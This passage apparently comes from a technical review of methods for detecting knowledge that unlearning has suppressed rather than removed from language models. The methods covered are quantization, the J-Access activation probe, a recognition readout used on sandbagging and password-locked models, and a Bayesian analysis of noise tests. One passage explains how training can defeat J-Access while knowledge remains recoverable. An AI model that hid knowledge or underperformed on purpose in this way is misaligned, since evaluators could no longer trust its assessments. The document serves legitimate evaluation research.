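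Testing with compression also takes little compute, because it needs only a handful of compressed copies. The result does not depend on a random draw, so a tester is much less likely to mistake a lucky high score among hundreds for recovery. When general ability affects scores on the forget set, the test still needs a control, because compression also changes general ability.

Like noise, quantization can miss suppressed knowledge. Ranjan and colleagues concentrate unlearning in the few layers where the forget-set gradient is large compared with the retain-set gradient, to make the edits less likely to vanish in rounding. They report that their models kept the forgotten text suppressed better than competing methods did at both eight and four bits, but they do not claim to guarantee erasure. An edit that survives rounding may still hide knowledge that fine-tuning would bring back.

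### Looking for the answer in the activations

Two methods from 2026 look for leftover knowledge without changing the model. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced J-Access, which checks whether a forgotten name is close to reaching the model's output. They ask the model questions that point to a forgotten author without containing the answer, and keep those on which the model does not say the name. They then use the average effect of each layer on the ones after it to estimate which words the activations in the middle and later layers push the model towards. A question counts as a hit if part of the name is among the ten most favoured tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions.

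The score places the unlearned model between two reference models:

$$J = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{control}}},$$

where *A* is the share of questions with a hit. A score of 0 matches the never-trained control and a score of 1 matches the original model. Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors with eight methods. The share of hits was above the control's in 85% of the models, significantly so in 73%, and the median score was 0.69.

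Song and colleagues also checked the J-Access score against later recovery. They fine-tuned the models on some forgotten authors, tested them on others, and subtracted the recovery that the same training produced in the control. The score had a rank correlation of 0.35 with this extra recovery, and models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover (a correlation of −0.70). A version of the score that looked for words from the answers as well as names did better, with a correlation of 0.71 when they compared models within each unlearning method.

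J-Access did not predict which facts would return. At ranking facts that later came back above those that did not, it scored between 0.504 and 0.555, where 0.5 is chance. Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, where a tester would need it most, its correlation with recovery was only 0.18.

A developer can also defeat J-Access. Song and colleagues added a penalty to unlearning that lowered the J-Access score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after the fine-tuning attack rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The model had learned to keep the names out of the places that J-Access inspects. A developer who trained a model to give a flat curve under Gaussian noise might get the same result.

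*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a technique from criminal investigation in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and watches for a stronger reaction. The method gives the model a question with its options and records the activation at the last token of each option. It then computes the average difference between the activations for right and wrong options, using questions the model is known to answer correctly. It takes the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction to be the one the model recognises.

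Across eight models prompted to answer wrongly, this readout found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models did not know. It also worked on password-locked models. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model uses this signal when it answers.

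After unlearning, the readout fell to the level of unknown questions, most completely with RMU. Dingeto treats this drop as what separates erased knowledge from hidden knowledge, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. That is a much weaker condition than removal from the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released. For RMU, then, a readout at the level of unknown questions means that the model cannot currently use the knowledge, but it is little evidence about whether the weights still contain it.

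J-Access and the recognition readout gave different results for RMU. The median J-Access score for RMU models was 0.88, close to the original model's level. The two methods used different forget sets, and RMU may have changed the TOFU models less. J-Access also searches several layers for any trace of a name, while the recognition readout depends on one direction at one layer, which RMU's scrambling could easily disturb.

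The recognition readout suits sandbagging better than unlearning. It can show that a model has learned an answer it does not output, without the hundreds of runs that a noise sweep needs. J-Access is better for comparing unlearned models, but it needs both the original model and a never-trained control. Both methods can miss knowledge that is in the weights but does not appear in the activations. Weight noise might expose some of that knowledge, because it changes the model's computation instead of only reading its activations.

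### What a flat noise curve is worth

If adding noise raises the unlearned model's accuracy clearly more than the control's, on questions the tester did not use to choose the noise, that is good evidence of suppressed knowledge. A flat accuracy curve is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because random noise may fail to recover knowledge that is still there.

Suppose that 75% of a group of unlearned models still contain the forgotten knowledge, which is close to the 73% that J-Access placed significantly above the control. Suppose also that noise produces a confirmed bump in 30% of those models and in 2% of the models that have really lost the knowledge. Both of these rates are invented, because nobody has measured them. Bayes' rule then gives

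$$P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{bump}) = \frac{0.75\times 0.30}{0.75\times 0.30 + 0.25\times 0.02} \approx 0.98,$$

$$P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{no bump}) = \frac{0.75\times 0.70}{0.75\times 0.70 + 0.25\times 0.98} \approx 0.68.$$

A bump in the noise curve raises the probability that the model has suppressed knowledge from 75% to 98%, while a flat curve lowers it only to 68%. Suppose that fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others detects suppressed knowledge 90% of the time, with the same false alarm rate as the noise test. A negative result would then lower the probability from 75% to 23%.

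The assumed 30% rate at which noise finds suppressed knowledge may be too high. No random vector unlocked the password-locked maths model at temperature 0, and random directions recovered nothing significant from models that a computed direction partly restored. If noise found suppressed knowledge in only 5% of the models that have it, a flat curve would lower the probability that a model has suppressed knowledge from 75% to 74%, and a confirmed bump would still raise it to 88%.
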